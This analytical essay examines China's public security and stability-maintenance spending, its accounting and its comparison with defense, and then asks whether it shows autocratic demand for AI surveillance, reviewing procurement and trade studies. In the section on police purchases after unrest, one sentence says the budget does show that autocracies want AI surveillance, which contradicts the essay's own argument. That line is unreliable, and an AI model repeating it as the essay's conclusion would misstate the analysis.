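# China's stability-maintenance budget as evidence of autocratic demand for AI surveillance

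## What was reported in 2011, and what does the figure count?

China's government publishes a yearly total for "public security", which covers police, courts, prosecutors, jails and a paramilitary force. In March 2011 news agencies reported that this total had overtaken the defense budget. Commentators have since cited the comparison as a sign of how much an autocracy will pay for political control. Some extend the argument to artificial intelligence, reasoning that rulers who spend this heavily on policing their own population should be eager to buy software that recognizes faces and tracks people through a city. How far the figure supports that argument depends first on what it counts.

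The figures came from the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's parliament, where the Ministry of Finance reports the past year's spending and presents a plan for the next. Reuters' *China internal security spending jumps past army budget* (2011) reported that the government planned to spend 624.4 billion yuan (about 95 billion US dollars) on public security in 2011, a rise of 13.8 percent, and 601.1 billion on the People's Liberation Army, a rise of 12.7 percent. By its figures, public security spending was already slightly higher than defense spending in 2010, at 548.6 billion yuan against 532.1 billion. Hook (2011), in the Financial Times, put 2010 defense spending at 533.4 billion, and Bloomberg's *China’s Spending on Internal Policing Outstrips Defense Budget* (2011) put it at 533.5 billion. Reuters probably printed the budgeted amount, since Bloomberg reported that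 defense had overshot its budget by 0.3 percent, which implies a budget of about 532 billion.

All three reports tied the money to fear of unrest. Anonymous messages online were calling for rallies to start a Chinese "Jasmine Revolution" after the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt, and police stood at nearly every major street corner in Beijing. The first of those rallies took place on 20 February 2011, after the 2010 money had been spent, so the earlier riots in Tibet and Xinjiang, which Hook also pointed to, fit the timing better. The only mention of technology was a guess by Andrew Gilholm, an analyst at the consultancy Control Risks, who told Hook that the cost of keeping ahead of social media might be playing a part.

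### Stability maintenance and public security spending

Much of the later confusion comes from treating two Chinese terms as one. The first is *weiwen*, or stability maintenance, the party-state's term for preventing and suppressing unrest, petitions and dissent. It is a policy goal with no line in the national budget. According to an article in the Deccan Herald, the police and other departments carry out the work jointly, down to the neighborhood and village, and it includes everyday crime-fighting as well as stopping petitioners on their way to government offices and curbing protests by farmers who have lost their land. Local officials have strong reasons to take part. Under the "one-ballot veto" rule, in place since 1991, an official who fails to keep public order fails the performance evaluation, whatever the results in other areas.

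Public security spending (*gonggong anquan zhichu*) is an accounting category of the Ministry of Finance. Adrian Zenz, who researches China's ethnic policy, lists the recipients in China Brief's *China's Domestic Security Spending* (2018): the police, the People's Armed Police (PAP), the courts, the prosecutors, the justice administration and national security. The regular police receive the most, about half of the total in 2012. The PAP, the paramilitary force for internal security, cost 93.4 billion yuan in 2010, or 17 percent of the total, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Main Items of National Government Expenditure of Central and Local Governments (2010)*. The PAP also included firefighting and forestry units until a reorganization in 2017–2018. Reuters also named national security as a recipient, but the government does not publish a budget for the Ministry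 of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, and it is unclear whether the total includes any of the ministry's costs.

Commentators soon equated public security spending with stability maintenance (wei-wen). Xie Yue, a political scientist at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Reuters that the public security figure was a gauge of spending on stability. Within days, China Brief's *Beijing’s “Wei-Wen” Imperative Steals the Thunder at NPC* (2011) called the 624.4 billion yuan the "wei-wen budget". An early objection came from a policing scholar, whose commentary on the Bloomberg story, *Chinese policing spending* (2011), argued that the size of the sum mattered less than what "internal security" meant in budgetary terms, since the army, the PAP and the Ministry of Public Security all do some policing.

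The category is too broad to measure weiwen. It includes the pay of police who investigate burglaries and judges who hear contract disputes, and no published breakdown separates their work from the surveillance of dissidents. The label is also flexible. Murray Scot Tanner, a researcher at the US research group CNA, told Reuters that once stability becomes a leadership priority with money attached, all sorts of people will argue that their project is critical to it.

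The figure is also too narrow. In a June 2010 talk, written up in Asia Society's *China* (2010), the political scientist Pei Minxin described how local officials went to bus and railway stations at five every morning to keep petitioners from reaching Beijing. Their hours are not counted as security spending, and according to Pei, neither are the emergency funds that governments use to settle disputes. In Radio Free Asia's *China to Spend 'At Least' U.S.$25 Billion on 'Maintaining Stability'* (2016), Bruce Lui, a journalism lecturer in Hong Kong, added to the list: unofficial detention centers, private guards, and the "interceptors" whom local governments hire to detain complainants in the capital. Xie himself said that real stability spending was far above the official data, according to a fuller text of the Reuters story in Business Recorder (2011). Zenz adds that the totals leave out billions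 of dollars of security-related urban management and surveillance technology projects.

The 2012 budget again put public security (701.76 billion yuan) above defense (670.27 billion). An unnamed Finance Ministry representative told the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that foreign media had deliberately misrepresented the public security budget as stability spending (translated in China Media Project, 2012). The representative said that the category included public health, public transportation, construction safety and food safety inspection, and that China's ratio was normal because most countries other than the United States and France spend more on public safety than on their armed forces.

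The explanation about health and transport met with immediate disbelief. Xie Wen, a former general manager of Yahoo! China, asked online whether public health was not already budgeted under health, and construction safety under construction. The ministry's own documents support him. Its report on 2010, which the state news agency published in English as Xinhua's *Full Text* (2011), has separate headings for medical care and transportation. The passage on public security covers funding for prosecutors, courts and police, and disaster preparation and emergency response. The confusion comes partly from the Chinese phrase *gonggong anquan*, which translates equally well as "public security" and "public safety". The official relied on the second, milder sense. The ministry gave poor reasons, but it was right that the heading is not a stability budget, and its claim about other countries does not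 depend on those reasons.

### Budgets, final accounts and the year of the crossover

Each March the government announces a budget for the year's planned spending, and the following March it reports what it spent. The statistics yearbook later publishes the figure from the final accounts, which can differ slightly. For public security in 2010, these figures were 514.0 billion, 548.6 billion and 551.8 billion yuan. The 34.6 billion yuan overspend reported in March 2011 was larger than the gap between public security and defense that made the headlines.

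In April 2010, sociologists at Tsinghua University in Beijing published a report on the costs of stability maintenance, and their figure of 514 billion yuan spread quickly. Kelly (2010), in *Costs of maintaining stability in China*, quoted it as "this year's" budget, up 8.9 percent after a rise of 16 percent the year before. Ching (2010), in *To stem social unrest, Beijing should learn to watch less, listen more*, also took it as the sum for 2010. The Asia Society's account of Pei's talk, however, gave it as 514 billion dollars, spent "last year", beside a defense budget of 530 billion dollars. Both the currency and the year are wrong. At the exchange rate in the Bloomberg story, 514 billion yuan was about 78 billion dollars. Final spending in 2009 was 474.4 billion yuan, and Reuters later gave 514.0 billion as the government's initial budget for 2010. The Tsinghua figure was therefore the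 official plan for public security in 2010, not an independent estimate of weiwen costs or a result for 2009. It was lower than the plan for defense, so Pei's claim that China spent more on domestic than on national security rested on the unbudgeted costs he added.

Zenz assembled the final figures for 2007 to 2016 from the National Bureau of Statistics and added figures for 2017.

| Year | Defense (billion yuan) | Public security (billion yuan) | Public security as % of defense |
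|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 355.5 | 348.6 | 98.1 |
| 2008 | 417.9 | 406.0 | 97.2 |
| 2009 | 495.1 | 474.4 | 95.8 |
| 2010 | 533.3 | 551.8 | 103.5 |
| 2011 | 602.8 | 630.4 | 104.6 |
| 2012 | 669.2 | 711.2 | 106.3 |
| 2013 | 741.1 | 778.6 | 105.1 |
| 2014 | 829.0 | 835.7 | 100.8 |
| 2015 | 908.8 | 938.0 | 103.2 |
| 2016 | 976.6 | 1,103.2 | 113.0 |
| 2017 | 1,046 (estimate) | 1,240 | about 119 |

Public security and defense spending were close before 2010 and stayed close for several years afterwards, with less than 7 billion yuan between them in 2014. Public security overtook defense in 2010 partly because defense spending grew by only 7.7 percent that year, after growing by 18.5 percent in 2009. If defense had kept growing at its 2009 rate, it would have stayed ahead. The gap became wide only in 2016, long after the reports that made the comparison famous. That year public security spending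 grew by 17.6 percent and passed a trillion yuan, while defense spending grew by 7.5 percent.

The table also shows that public security first overtook defense in 2010 by money spent and in 2011 by budget, so either date is correct if the writer makes clear which measure is in use. Hook dated the crossover to 2010, as did Reuters a year later in a story that ran as International Business Times' *China domestic security spending rises to $111 billion* (2012). In China, the scholar Wu printed the final figures for 2010 in *以社会公正奠定社会安全的基础*, an article on social justice as the basis of social security, and also called the crossover the first. The budget crossover came a year later because the government had budgeted more for defense than for public security in 2010. Reuters was counting by budget when it wrote in 2013, in a passage that the Atlantic Council reproduced, that domestic security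 would exceed the defense budget "for a third year in a row".

Radio Free Asia dates the crossover to 2013, which fits neither measure. It adds in the same sentence that the government had published no total since then, so the most likely explanation is that the last year with a published total was mistaken for the first year of the crossover.

### What the government stopped publishing after 2013

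China continued to publish its national spending on public security after 2013, although many reports said it had stopped. Zenz explains that the Ministry of Finance dropped the national total from its annual spending and budget reports, where journalists looked for it each March, but kept the central government's figure. The National Bureau of Statistics still provided the national total in its database. The 2017 total could also be calculated from the ministry's own report, where a chart label gave public security as a percentage of all government spending. Zenz used that percentage to work out a total of 1,240 billion yuan. His own estimate, built up from the budgets of 18 provinces and regions and the central plan, was 1,223 billion, close enough to make the result credible.

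Local governments pay for most policing, so the central government's figure is a poor guide to the total. Of the 551.8 billion yuan spent in 2010, the central government spent 87.5 billion directly and local governments spent 464.3 billion, some of it from central transfers. Xie (2013) describes how local officials must keep order without enough money from higher levels of government. By contrast, about 97 percent of defense spending is central, so comparing the two central figures counts nearly all defense spending but only a small part of spending on policing.

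The budget figures could mislead readers before 2013 too. The English text of the ministry's report on 2010 lists 147.5 billion yuan for public security, including transfers to local governments, and 518.2 billion for defense. A reader with only that document would have concluded that China spent less than a third as much on internal security as on its armed forces. Reuters found the national totals in the tables of the Chinese-language version.

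The error became harder to avoid once the annual reports no longer included those totals. Radio Free Asia reported in March 2016 that China would spend 166.8 billion yuan (25.6 billion dollars) on public security that year, against a military budget of around 950 billion yuan. It warned that the true sum was probably much higher, and Lui suggested that unofficial items could raise it above defense spending. In the final accounts for 2016, official spending alone on public security was 13 percent higher than defense spending and more than six times the figure Radio Free Asia had reported.

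Chinese state media made use of the confusion. In February 2018 the state broadcaster CGTN criticized an unnamed Western report for putting the 2016 total at 26 billion dollars, which it called a "vague estimate". Zenz pointed out that the official total was about 175 billion dollars. Some provincial governments have similarly narrowed their reporting. Tibet stopped publishing a budget for the whole region in its 2016/17 report and now gives only the regional government's own spending, so Zenz had to estimate its 2017 total from the accounts of five of its seven prefectures and cities.

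## Does the comparison with defense show unusually heavy spending on control?

Comparing the stability-maintenance and defense totals shows which threats the leadership fears more only if the totals cover roughly what their names suggest, and if countries without heavy political control spend their money differently. Both assumptions have problems, but commentators often read the totals this way. The Heritage Foundation's *China Copes With Insecurity by Boosting National Security Spending* (2018), a commentary from a conservative US think tank, inferred from the growing sums that Beijing believes domestic threats are outpacing external ones.

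### The People's Armed Police

The most important accounting choice is whether to count the paramilitary People's Armed Police (PAP) as internal security or as defense. In 2012 the PAP received 17.5 percent of the 711.2 billion yuan spent on public security, or about 124 billion. Without it, internal security spending falls to about 587 billion yuan, well below the 669 billion spent on defense. If the PAP is counted as defense, defense spending rises to about 794 billion yuan, and internal security spending is 74 percent of that. With the PAP included, internal security spending exceeded defense spending by only 42 billion yuan, so counting a third of the PAP's budget as defense would have been enough to erase the difference.

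In other years, the comparison is just as sensitive to how the PAP is counted. In 2010, when domestic security spending first exceeded defense spending, the PAP cost five times the gap between them. Even the widest gap in Zenz's series, an estimated 194 billion yuan in 2017, was close to the PAP's cost of 205.6 billion yuan in 2018.

The PAP can reasonably be counted as either defense or internal security. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham 2024) counts it as defense, as do many analysts of the Chinese military. Before the reorganization of 2017–2018, the force answered to both the civilian State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the army. It now answers only to the commission. But its work is mostly internal. *Coercive capacity and the durability of the Chinese communist state* (Wang 2014) places it in the front line when the state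 represses mass protests, and the government stations more of it in sensitive regions. The finance ministry also kept it under public security after the change of command. For a question about political control, what a force does matters more than who commands it, so the PAP probably belongs on the internal side, though the crossover still depends on that choice.

The reorganization also made the figures harder to compare over time. Official PAP spending fell from 205.6 billion yuan in 2018 to 123.6 billion in 2019, although the same official table gives the 2019 figure as 118.7 percent of the 2018 one. The drop probably reflects money moving with transferred units rather than a 40 percent cut in the force's funding. The border guards went to the Ministry of Public Security, and the firefighters and forestry troops went to a new Ministry of Emergency Management, whose budget is outside public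 security spending. These transfers partly explain why the public security total was nearly flat from 2018 to 2021.

### Spending outside both totals

China's official defense budget omits substantial military spending. For 2024, when the official figure was 1,670 billion yuan, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham add 267 billion for military pensions and support to soldiers' families, 251 billion for research and development, and smaller sums for the coast guard and defense construction. Excluding the PAP, these additions total about 542 billion yuan, or 32 percent of the official budget.

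The public security total is also incomplete. It leaves out many surveillance projects and probably state security, as well as the Communist Party's political-legal commissions, which direct the police, prosecutors and courts, and the Ministry of Emergency Management, which spent 68.5 billion yuan in 2022. The government has also earmarked a further 700–800 billion yuan from special treasury bonds for "major national strategies" and "security capacity-building in key areas". Despite the security label, the latest round seems to have gone mostly to railways, highways and airports.

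If off-budget military items were proportionally as large in 2012 as in 2024, true defense spending in 2012 was roughly 886 billion yuan. To match that, internal security, including the PAP, would have needed about 175 billion yuan of hidden spending, a quarter of its official total. Emergency management would supply only a small part of that, since its 2022 budget equaled about 5 percent of public security spending. State security and surveillance projects might supply the rest, but outsiders cannot check. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham insist that analysts comparing China with the United States add the same kinds of items to both sides. By that rule, anyone who adds soldiers' pensions to defense should also look for police pensions outside the public security budget. It is unclear which total is larger once hidden items are included.

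### A steady share of a growing budget

Official spending on public security doubled between 2012 and 2022, to 1.44 trillion yuan, but so did the rest of the budget. Public security's share of all government spending therefore barely changed, from 5.6 percent to 5.5 percent. The share is higher than in 1992, but for three decades it has mostly stayed between 5 and 7 percent. In *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity*, Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2017) found that in the two decades to 2012, when the alarm about the budget began, domestic security spending was neither unprecedented nor growing as a share of national spending.

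The pattern is less even over shorter periods. Zenz calculated in China Brief that total spending grew 51 percent faster than security spending during Hu Jintao's second term as party leader (2007–2012), and that security spending grew 34 percent faster than the total under Xi Jinping from 2013 to 2017. Even so, security took a larger share of the budget in 2007–2008 than in 2016–2017. Whether security's share appears to rise or fall therefore depends on whether the count starts in 2013 or 2007.

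The steady share is evidence against the idea that China has been diverting an ever larger part of its budget to the police. It does not prove that the leadership's priorities stayed the same, because other departments may be doing more security work out of their own budgets. Since 2025, for example, local authorities have had to draw up emergency plans that require bodies such as education departments to prepare for "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots.

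Public security spending probably no longer exceeds defense spending. The 2024 defense budget was 7.2 percent higher than the year before, which puts 2023 at about 1.56 trillion yuan. Defense spending grew by between 7 and 8 percent in 2016, 2017 and 2024. If it grew at a similar rate in 2023, defense spending in 2022 was about 1.45 trillion yuan, level with public security or slightly above it. To match defense again by 2024, public security would have had to grow by 16 percent in two years, a little faster than its average over the previous decade. With emergency management added back, however, public security would still have been ahead in 2022, at about 1.51 trillion yuan. The change is therefore weak evidence that Beijing fears its own population less, since it may simply reflect the transfer of firefighters to another ministry.

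### Other countries

Some democracies also spend more on public order than on defense. Costa Rica necessarily does, because it has had no army since the late 1940s. European Union government accounts for 2022 show that member states together spent about 1.7 percent of GDP on public order and safety (police, fire services, courts and prisons) and about 1.3 percent on defense. The Finance Ministry official who called China's ratio normal in 2012 was broadly right, at least about Europe. The United States is the exception, and China's ratio looks unusual beside it. The US Department of Defense had 846 billion dollars in 2024, about five times what Zenz estimates the country spent on internal security in 2017. The ratio depends as much on the size of a country's army as on how closely the state watches its people.

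Spending per person is a better measure. Greitens estimated that in 2013 China spent about $92 per person on domestic security, far less than the United States ($489) or Russia ($393).

Zenz objected that a dollar buys far more policing in China, where wages are lower. Adjusting for purchasing power, he put China's domestic security spending in 2017 at $349 billion, more than double an estimated $165 billion for the United States. He based the American figure on Greitens's 2013 estimate, which he raised in line with federal budgets. It covers federal agencies as well as state and local police, courts and prisons. It also includes the National Guard as a rough equivalent of the People's Armed Police.

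Adjusting for purchasing power is fair in principle, since police work is mostly local labor, but the headline comparison uses national totals, and China has more than four times as many people as the United States. Zenz's figure comes to about 250 dollars per person, half the American level. The figure also depends on the conversion rate. Zenz used 3.55 yuan to the dollar. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham cite the World Bank's 2017 rate for the whole economy, 4.2, which would lower China's total to about 295 billion dollars. The World Bank rate for machinery and equipment is 9.3, higher than the market rate of about 6.8, because China pays extra for much advanced technology. Locally made cameras may well be cheaper than that rate suggests, but a single rate for a whole security budget will be wrong for some of it. Zenz himself notes that purchasing-power rates are not designed for security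 spending.

Zenz's regional figures are much stronger evidence of spending on political control.

| Domestic security spending per person (yuan, market exchange rates) | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (estimate) | 3,160 | 3,220 |
| Tibet | 2,890 | 3,137 (estimate) |
| Xinjiang | 1,255 | 2,417 |
| Beijing | 1,651 | 2,191 |
| Russia (estimate) | 2,170 | 2,060 |
| Shanghai | 1,393 | 1,471 |
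| Average of Chinese provinces and regions (without central spending) | 672 | 763 |

Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples, spent 5.45 billion yuan on domestic security in 2007, 30.05 billion in 2016 and 57.95 billion in 2017. Before 2009, its spending per person was barely above the national average. Catching up might explain some of the growth, because police in western China were thinly funded in the early 2000s, but spending rose by 93 percent in 2017 alone, after the regional party secretary, Chen Quanguo, had begun a drive to recruit police and build police stations. Adjusted for purchasing power and local wages, Xinjiang spent 32 percent more per person than the United States in 2017, and Tibet spent 37 percent more.

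Wealth does not explain the regional differences in spending. In 2017 Qinghai, a poor province where a quarter of the population is Tibetan, spent more per person than Shanghai. Between 2007 and 2016, spending rose by 234 percent across Sichuan and by 295 percent in its two Tibetan prefectures, where there had been many self-immolations. Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang spent 2.8 times as much per person as the rest of the country in 2012 and more than three times as much in 2022. Some of this difference would exist under any government, because a capital has embassies and leaders to guard and a thinly populated plateau is expensive to police. Those reasons do not explain the sudden rise in Xinjiang. The rise is hard to see in the national total because, even after doubling, Xinjiang's spending was less than 5 percent of it.

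### Does more money mean more control?

Even a large security budget may be a sign of weakness. Greitens mainly disputed the assumption that rising spending showed strong coercive capacity, meaning a state's ability to control its population by force or the threat of it. She argued that this capacity has to be judged against the threats a state faces, and that these grew over the same two decades as the budget. She also found that the places that struggled more than others to pay for their security forces overlapped with those where threats might be most acute. Overall, she saw more evidence of the limits of China's coercive capacity than of its strength. *Police Reform and State Coercive Capacity Building in China* (Lin and Xiong 2015) similarly describes police reform as an attempt to repair a system of social control that could no longer keep up with a more complex society.

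The local funding problem persists. Local governments paid 83 percent of internal security spending in 2012 and 86 percent in 2022, and their revenues have been falling lately. Some police bureaus appear to have made up the shortfall by imposing false or inflated fines and seizing property, sometimes outside their own jurisdictions, a practice known as "deep-sea fishing". This may frighten people, but it also adds to the grievances the police have to contain. China's top prosecutors launched a campaign against the practice in spring 2025.

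Wang takes the opposite view of the state's strength. He argues that the regime has lasted because it kept its police loyal and extended their reach. As a warning, he cites Georgia in 2003, where police who had gone unpaid for three months were unwilling to crack down during a political crisis. The Chinese leadership tied police chiefs to the regime by promoting them. By March 2012, more than 90 percent of provincial police chiefs sat in their province's leadership team, up from somewhat over half before 2005.

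Wang and Minzner (2015), in *The Rise of the Chinese Security State*, trace the security build-up to the early 1990s, when the leadership was responding to the Tiananmen protests and the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. Using a database of political-legal officials from 1978 to 2013, they show that police chiefs then rose above judges and prosecutors in the party hierarchy. Stability work also spread beyond the police, and by 2007 the national committee coordinating it had more than 40 member organizations, including the central bank and the tourism agency. In 2013 a deputy township head in Sichuan resigned, complaining that stability maintenance took up four months of his year. This evidence does not depend on the size of the public security budget, and much of the activity it describes would not appear in that budget.

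Greitens answers that police chiefs can gain political standing without becoming better able to manage society. Wang's own work gives this some support. In *Empowering the Police* (2014), he argues that promoted chiefs gain bargaining power and, with it, more influence over budgets. Some of the growth in spending may therefore reflect police influence within the government, whether or not the money improved public order.

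Wang's statistical evidence on funding is also open to both readings. Using data from 31 provinces for 1995–2006, Wang found that police budgets rose where employment in state-owned enterprises fell. State factories had kept files on their workers and watched them through party branches, so their closure left a gap for the police to fill. A fall of ten percentage points in the state sector's share of urban jobs was associated with an immediate rise in police funding of 1.93 yuan per person, almost 4 percent of the average. Wang also reports a long-run effect of 29.5 yuan, more than half the average, but that estimate deserves little weight because it requires funding to settle at a stable level, and in his model it has no tendency to do so. It does in his alternative model, which uses logarithms, and the coefficients there imply a long-run rise of only about 6 percent. Wang interprets the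 result as a state extending its reach. It fits Greitens's argument equally well, because a government that pays police to replace a cheaper form of control can spend more without controlling more.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Wang wants to explain why the regime has survived, while Greitens asks how well it can manage disputes and disorder. A regime can survive even if it manages them badly. Wang and Minzner suggest that the stability system may itself have encouraged protest. Because officials lose promotions over mass petitions, citizens have learned to threaten to petition en masse to win concessions, on matters from land seizures to commercial disputes.

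Later data have not settled the question. *Stability Maintenance, Preventive Repression, and Contentious Politics in China* compares public security spending with an original dataset of protests. It finds that higher spending correlates with fewer protests, but treats this as only modest support for the idea that the strategy works. It also finds that protests became larger and more frequent under Xi. Such correlations are hard to interpret because spending also rises after unrest. In one Hainan county where Wang did fieldwork, the police put down a large peasant protest in 2008 and received an extra 790,000 yuan the next year.

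## Does the budget show that autocracies want AI surveillance?

Stability-maintenance spending is cited as proof that a government values political control. On this argument, such governments will buy a great deal of AI because it makes control cheaper or more thorough.

The economists who have measured this demand most directly, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, do so without using the budget. *AI-tocracy* (2023) counts the contracts that Chinese police sign with facial-recognition companies and never mentions the public security total. The main text of their study of international trade, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, doesn't mention it either. Their findings may support the same conclusion, but they are separate evidence.

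### From a spending total to demand for AI

Inferring demand for AI from public security spending requires knowing how much of the money goes to political control, how much of that buys technology, and how much of the technology is AI. It also requires knowing whether a democracy in the same position would buy less.

The published accounts do not show the first share, and the second may be small. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei Minxin argues that Chinese surveillance relies heavily on human informants. If he is right, a large security effort is evidence of demand for informants at least as much as for surveillance technology.

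There is a rough count for the third share. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, collected 410,510 contracts signed by Chinese public security agencies between 2013 and 2019. Of these, 28,023, or about 7 percent, had a facial-recognition company as a supplier. They identified these contracts by supplier, not by product, and their list of companies includes hardware makers such as Hikvision, so some of the contracts may be mainly for cameras or other equipment.

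A share of contracts can differ from a share of spending, and *AI-tocracy* gives the number of contracts but not their combined value. Public security spending from 2013 to 2019 came to roughly 7.5 trillion yuan, assuming spending in 2018 and 2019 was somewhat above the 2017 level. The 28,023 contracts would have to average about 2.7 million yuan each to make up 1 percent of that total, and about 27 million to make up 10 percent. Even if their combined value were known, the share would be inexact, because the contracts include purchases by "smart city" and urban management offices, some of which the public security total omits.

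The headlines about the budget also predate the contract records, which begin two years later, in 2013. The police therefore did not use the money in those headlines to buy the technology in these contracts.

Surveillance technology may also change how much governments spend on security. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties as they adopted digital surveillance systems and found that the systems raised local public security spending. Xu argues that better information lets officials identify opponents and repress them individually, which gives the police more to do. A large budget may therefore be partly a result of earlier surveillance technology, and a poor guide to how much more the government wants. Beraja and colleagues, by contrast, found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after buying facial-recognition AI, and that more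 of the new recruits went to desk jobs. If AI replaces patrol officers, a government could have strong demand for it and still spend less on police. The two findings concern different technologies and do not contradict each other, but together they mean that demand for AI could raise or lower the budget.

### What Chinese police buy after unrest

Contracts are much better evidence of demand than budgets because they record actual purchases. *AI-tocracy* matched 2,997,105 contracts from the Ministry of Finance's procurement database, covering all levels of government from 2013 to 2019, against a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies. Only 1,095 of these companies had won public security contracts, with an average of about 26 each. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.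 The records end before police could buy systems built on today's large language models, so they do not show how much demand there is for newer kinds of AI.

To measure unrest, the researchers used GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, sorted them into protests, demands and threats, and assigned each to a prefecture, the level of government below the province.

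They then estimated an equation of this form:

AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a rich coastal city always buying more than a poor inland one. The quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country at once, such as the general growth of AI. β then measures how much more than usual, if at all, a prefecture buys after a quarter with more unrest than usual.

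The budget does show that autocracies want AI surveillance. When unrest rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies), purchases of AI surveillance rise by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate hardly changes when the researchers control for local GDP, population, government revenue or earlier AI purchases. Purchases are slightly higher before the unrest, jump in the quarter after it and then fade, which fits a response to unrest better than a long-planned program.

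According to the article's summary table, one standard deviation is 18.5 unrest events or 3.5 AI contracts, so 18.5 additional events are followed by about 0.7 additional contracts. Most prefectures have far less unrest than that, and the average one has 2.4 events and signs 1.7 contracts in a quarter. An additional 2.4 events would be followed by about 0.09 additional contracts, or 5 percent of average purchases. The police therefore buy most of their AI for reasons that this equation does not connect to recent local unrest. Some of those reasons may still be political. If officials in Xinjiang always fear unrest, or if Beijing orders the whole country to install more surveillance, the prefecture and quarter effects absorb the resulting purchases.

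Unrest might also coincide with a general rise in government technology spending. But an earlier draft of *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2021) reported that places with unrest did not buy more facial-recognition AI for purposes other than public security. This makes general enthusiasm for AI a less likely explanation.

#### Using the weather

Some other local change could still cause both the unrest and the purchases. A building boom, for example, might lead to land disputes and also give the police more money. The researchers therefore used the weather to identify unrest that happened partly by chance. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on the day of a planned protest, but it has no obvious direct effect on whether the police buy software three months later. If purchases still rise after unrest that the weather helped bring about, the unrest is more likely to be the cause.

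The researchers first predicted daily unrest from 18 weather measurements, combinations of them, and whether unrest was taking place elsewhere in China that day. They used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the useful predictors. They then added up the predictions by quarter and found that predicted unrest was followed by an increase in AI purchases of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the original estimate.

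The larger estimate deserves less weight than the original estimate of 0.20. The procedure splits the data at random, so its result depends partly on the "seed", the number that starts the random draw. The main results use seed 1. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with the first 100 seeds, the median estimate was 0.241, which they report in a footnote. This median suggests that the weather method mostly confirms the original estimate. Versions with fewer weather variables or different estimators also gave positive results, between 0.20 and 0.40.

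Weather alone does not strongly predict local unrest. The method's predictions work mainly because they combine local weather with unrest elsewhere in the country, which is not random. If prefectures with more thunderstorms tend to buy more AI during periods of nationwide unrest for some other reason, such as having more technology companies nearby, this could look like an effect of local unrest. Controls for local income and government revenue reduce the risk but do not remove it. No weather variable predicted AI purchases on its own when tested with LASSO, which is evidence against a direct effect of weather on police buying.

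#### How good are the unrest data?

News reports are an uncertain measure of unrest in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that some scholars think Beijing finds such reports useful for monitoring local officials. They also found very similar levels of unrest in other sources, including Radio Free Asia. Their results were similar for protests, demands and threats taken separately, even though censorship probably differs among the three.

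This defense is reasonable against steady under-reporting, which the prefecture effect removes anyway, but weaker against changes in journalists' attention. If journalists arrive in a city just as its government starts a security drive, recorded unrest and AI purchases will rise together even if actual unrest has not changed. "Unrest" also covers more than protests, which make up only a quarter of the events in the summary table. The rest are demands and threats, including calls for policy change and threats to boycott.

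Some of the article's totals are also inconsistent. The text gives 9,267 unrest events, but the averages in the summary table imply nearly 20,000. The text gives 6,557 AI contracts with public bodies outside public security, such as hospitals, schools and banks, but the table implies about 18,700, which would be more than local police signed. The article does not explain these differences. They leave it unclear whether the police are the main public buyers of facial-recognition AI in China, though they do not overturn the main result.

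#### Do the purchases show a demand for control?

The researchers treat a police contract signed after unrest as politically motivated, though they acknowledge that they cannot observe the motive. To argue that the AI purchases are not just for show, they cite purchases of high-resolution surveillance cameras, which rise by 0.42 to 0.44 standard deviations after a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest, about twice the response for AI. Facial-recognition software needs video, so buying both together suggests that the police intend to use the software.

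The camera result also suggests that unrest is more closely connected with demand for surveillance equipment in general than with demand for AI in particular. Scaled to average unrest as before, the effect equals about a third of all camera purchases, compared with 5 percent of AI contracts. Both figures are rough, because a few prefectures with very many events may drive them.

A police department may also use unrest to get equipment it already wanted, much as Tanner expected officials to do with the stability budget. The purchase would then show what the police can get approved after a protest, which may not be what the leadership thinks it needs to stay in power.

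The largest gap is that every buyer in the data is Chinese. Police in a democracy might also buy more cameras and software after riots, and *AI-tocracy* doesn't test whether they do. Showing that autocracies in particular want AI surveillance would require comparing countries.

### Who imports surveillance AI?

The trade study makes that comparison. The researchers started with a Carnegie Endowment bibliography on AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news reports for more sales abroad. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

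They grouped the importers by their score in the Polity project, which rates political systems from full autocracy to full democracy. Among the 100 largest economies, the average country made the following number of import deals.

| Average deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
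| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies import more than twice as much surveillance AI, measured by number of deals, but they are also richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics, controlling for the size of each economy and the distance between trading partners.

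On this measure, the imports of autocracies and weak democracies do lean more toward surveillance AI than those of strong democracies. They are 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to buy other frontier technologies from a given exporter, and only about half a point less likely to buy surveillance AI. The 3.3-point difference between these gaps is statistically clear, but it does not mean that they buy more surveillance AI than strong democracies do.

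The pattern is much stronger for Chinese exports. With the same controls, China is about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, and the researchers found no such difference for any other Chinese frontier technology. For American exports, the difference is close to zero. In a draft under the same title, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) reported that 45 percent of China's deals were with autocracies and weak democracies, compared with 23 percent of American deals. The averages in the newer version imply about 60 and 27 percent. The exact shares are unsettled, but both versions show the contrast between the two exporters.

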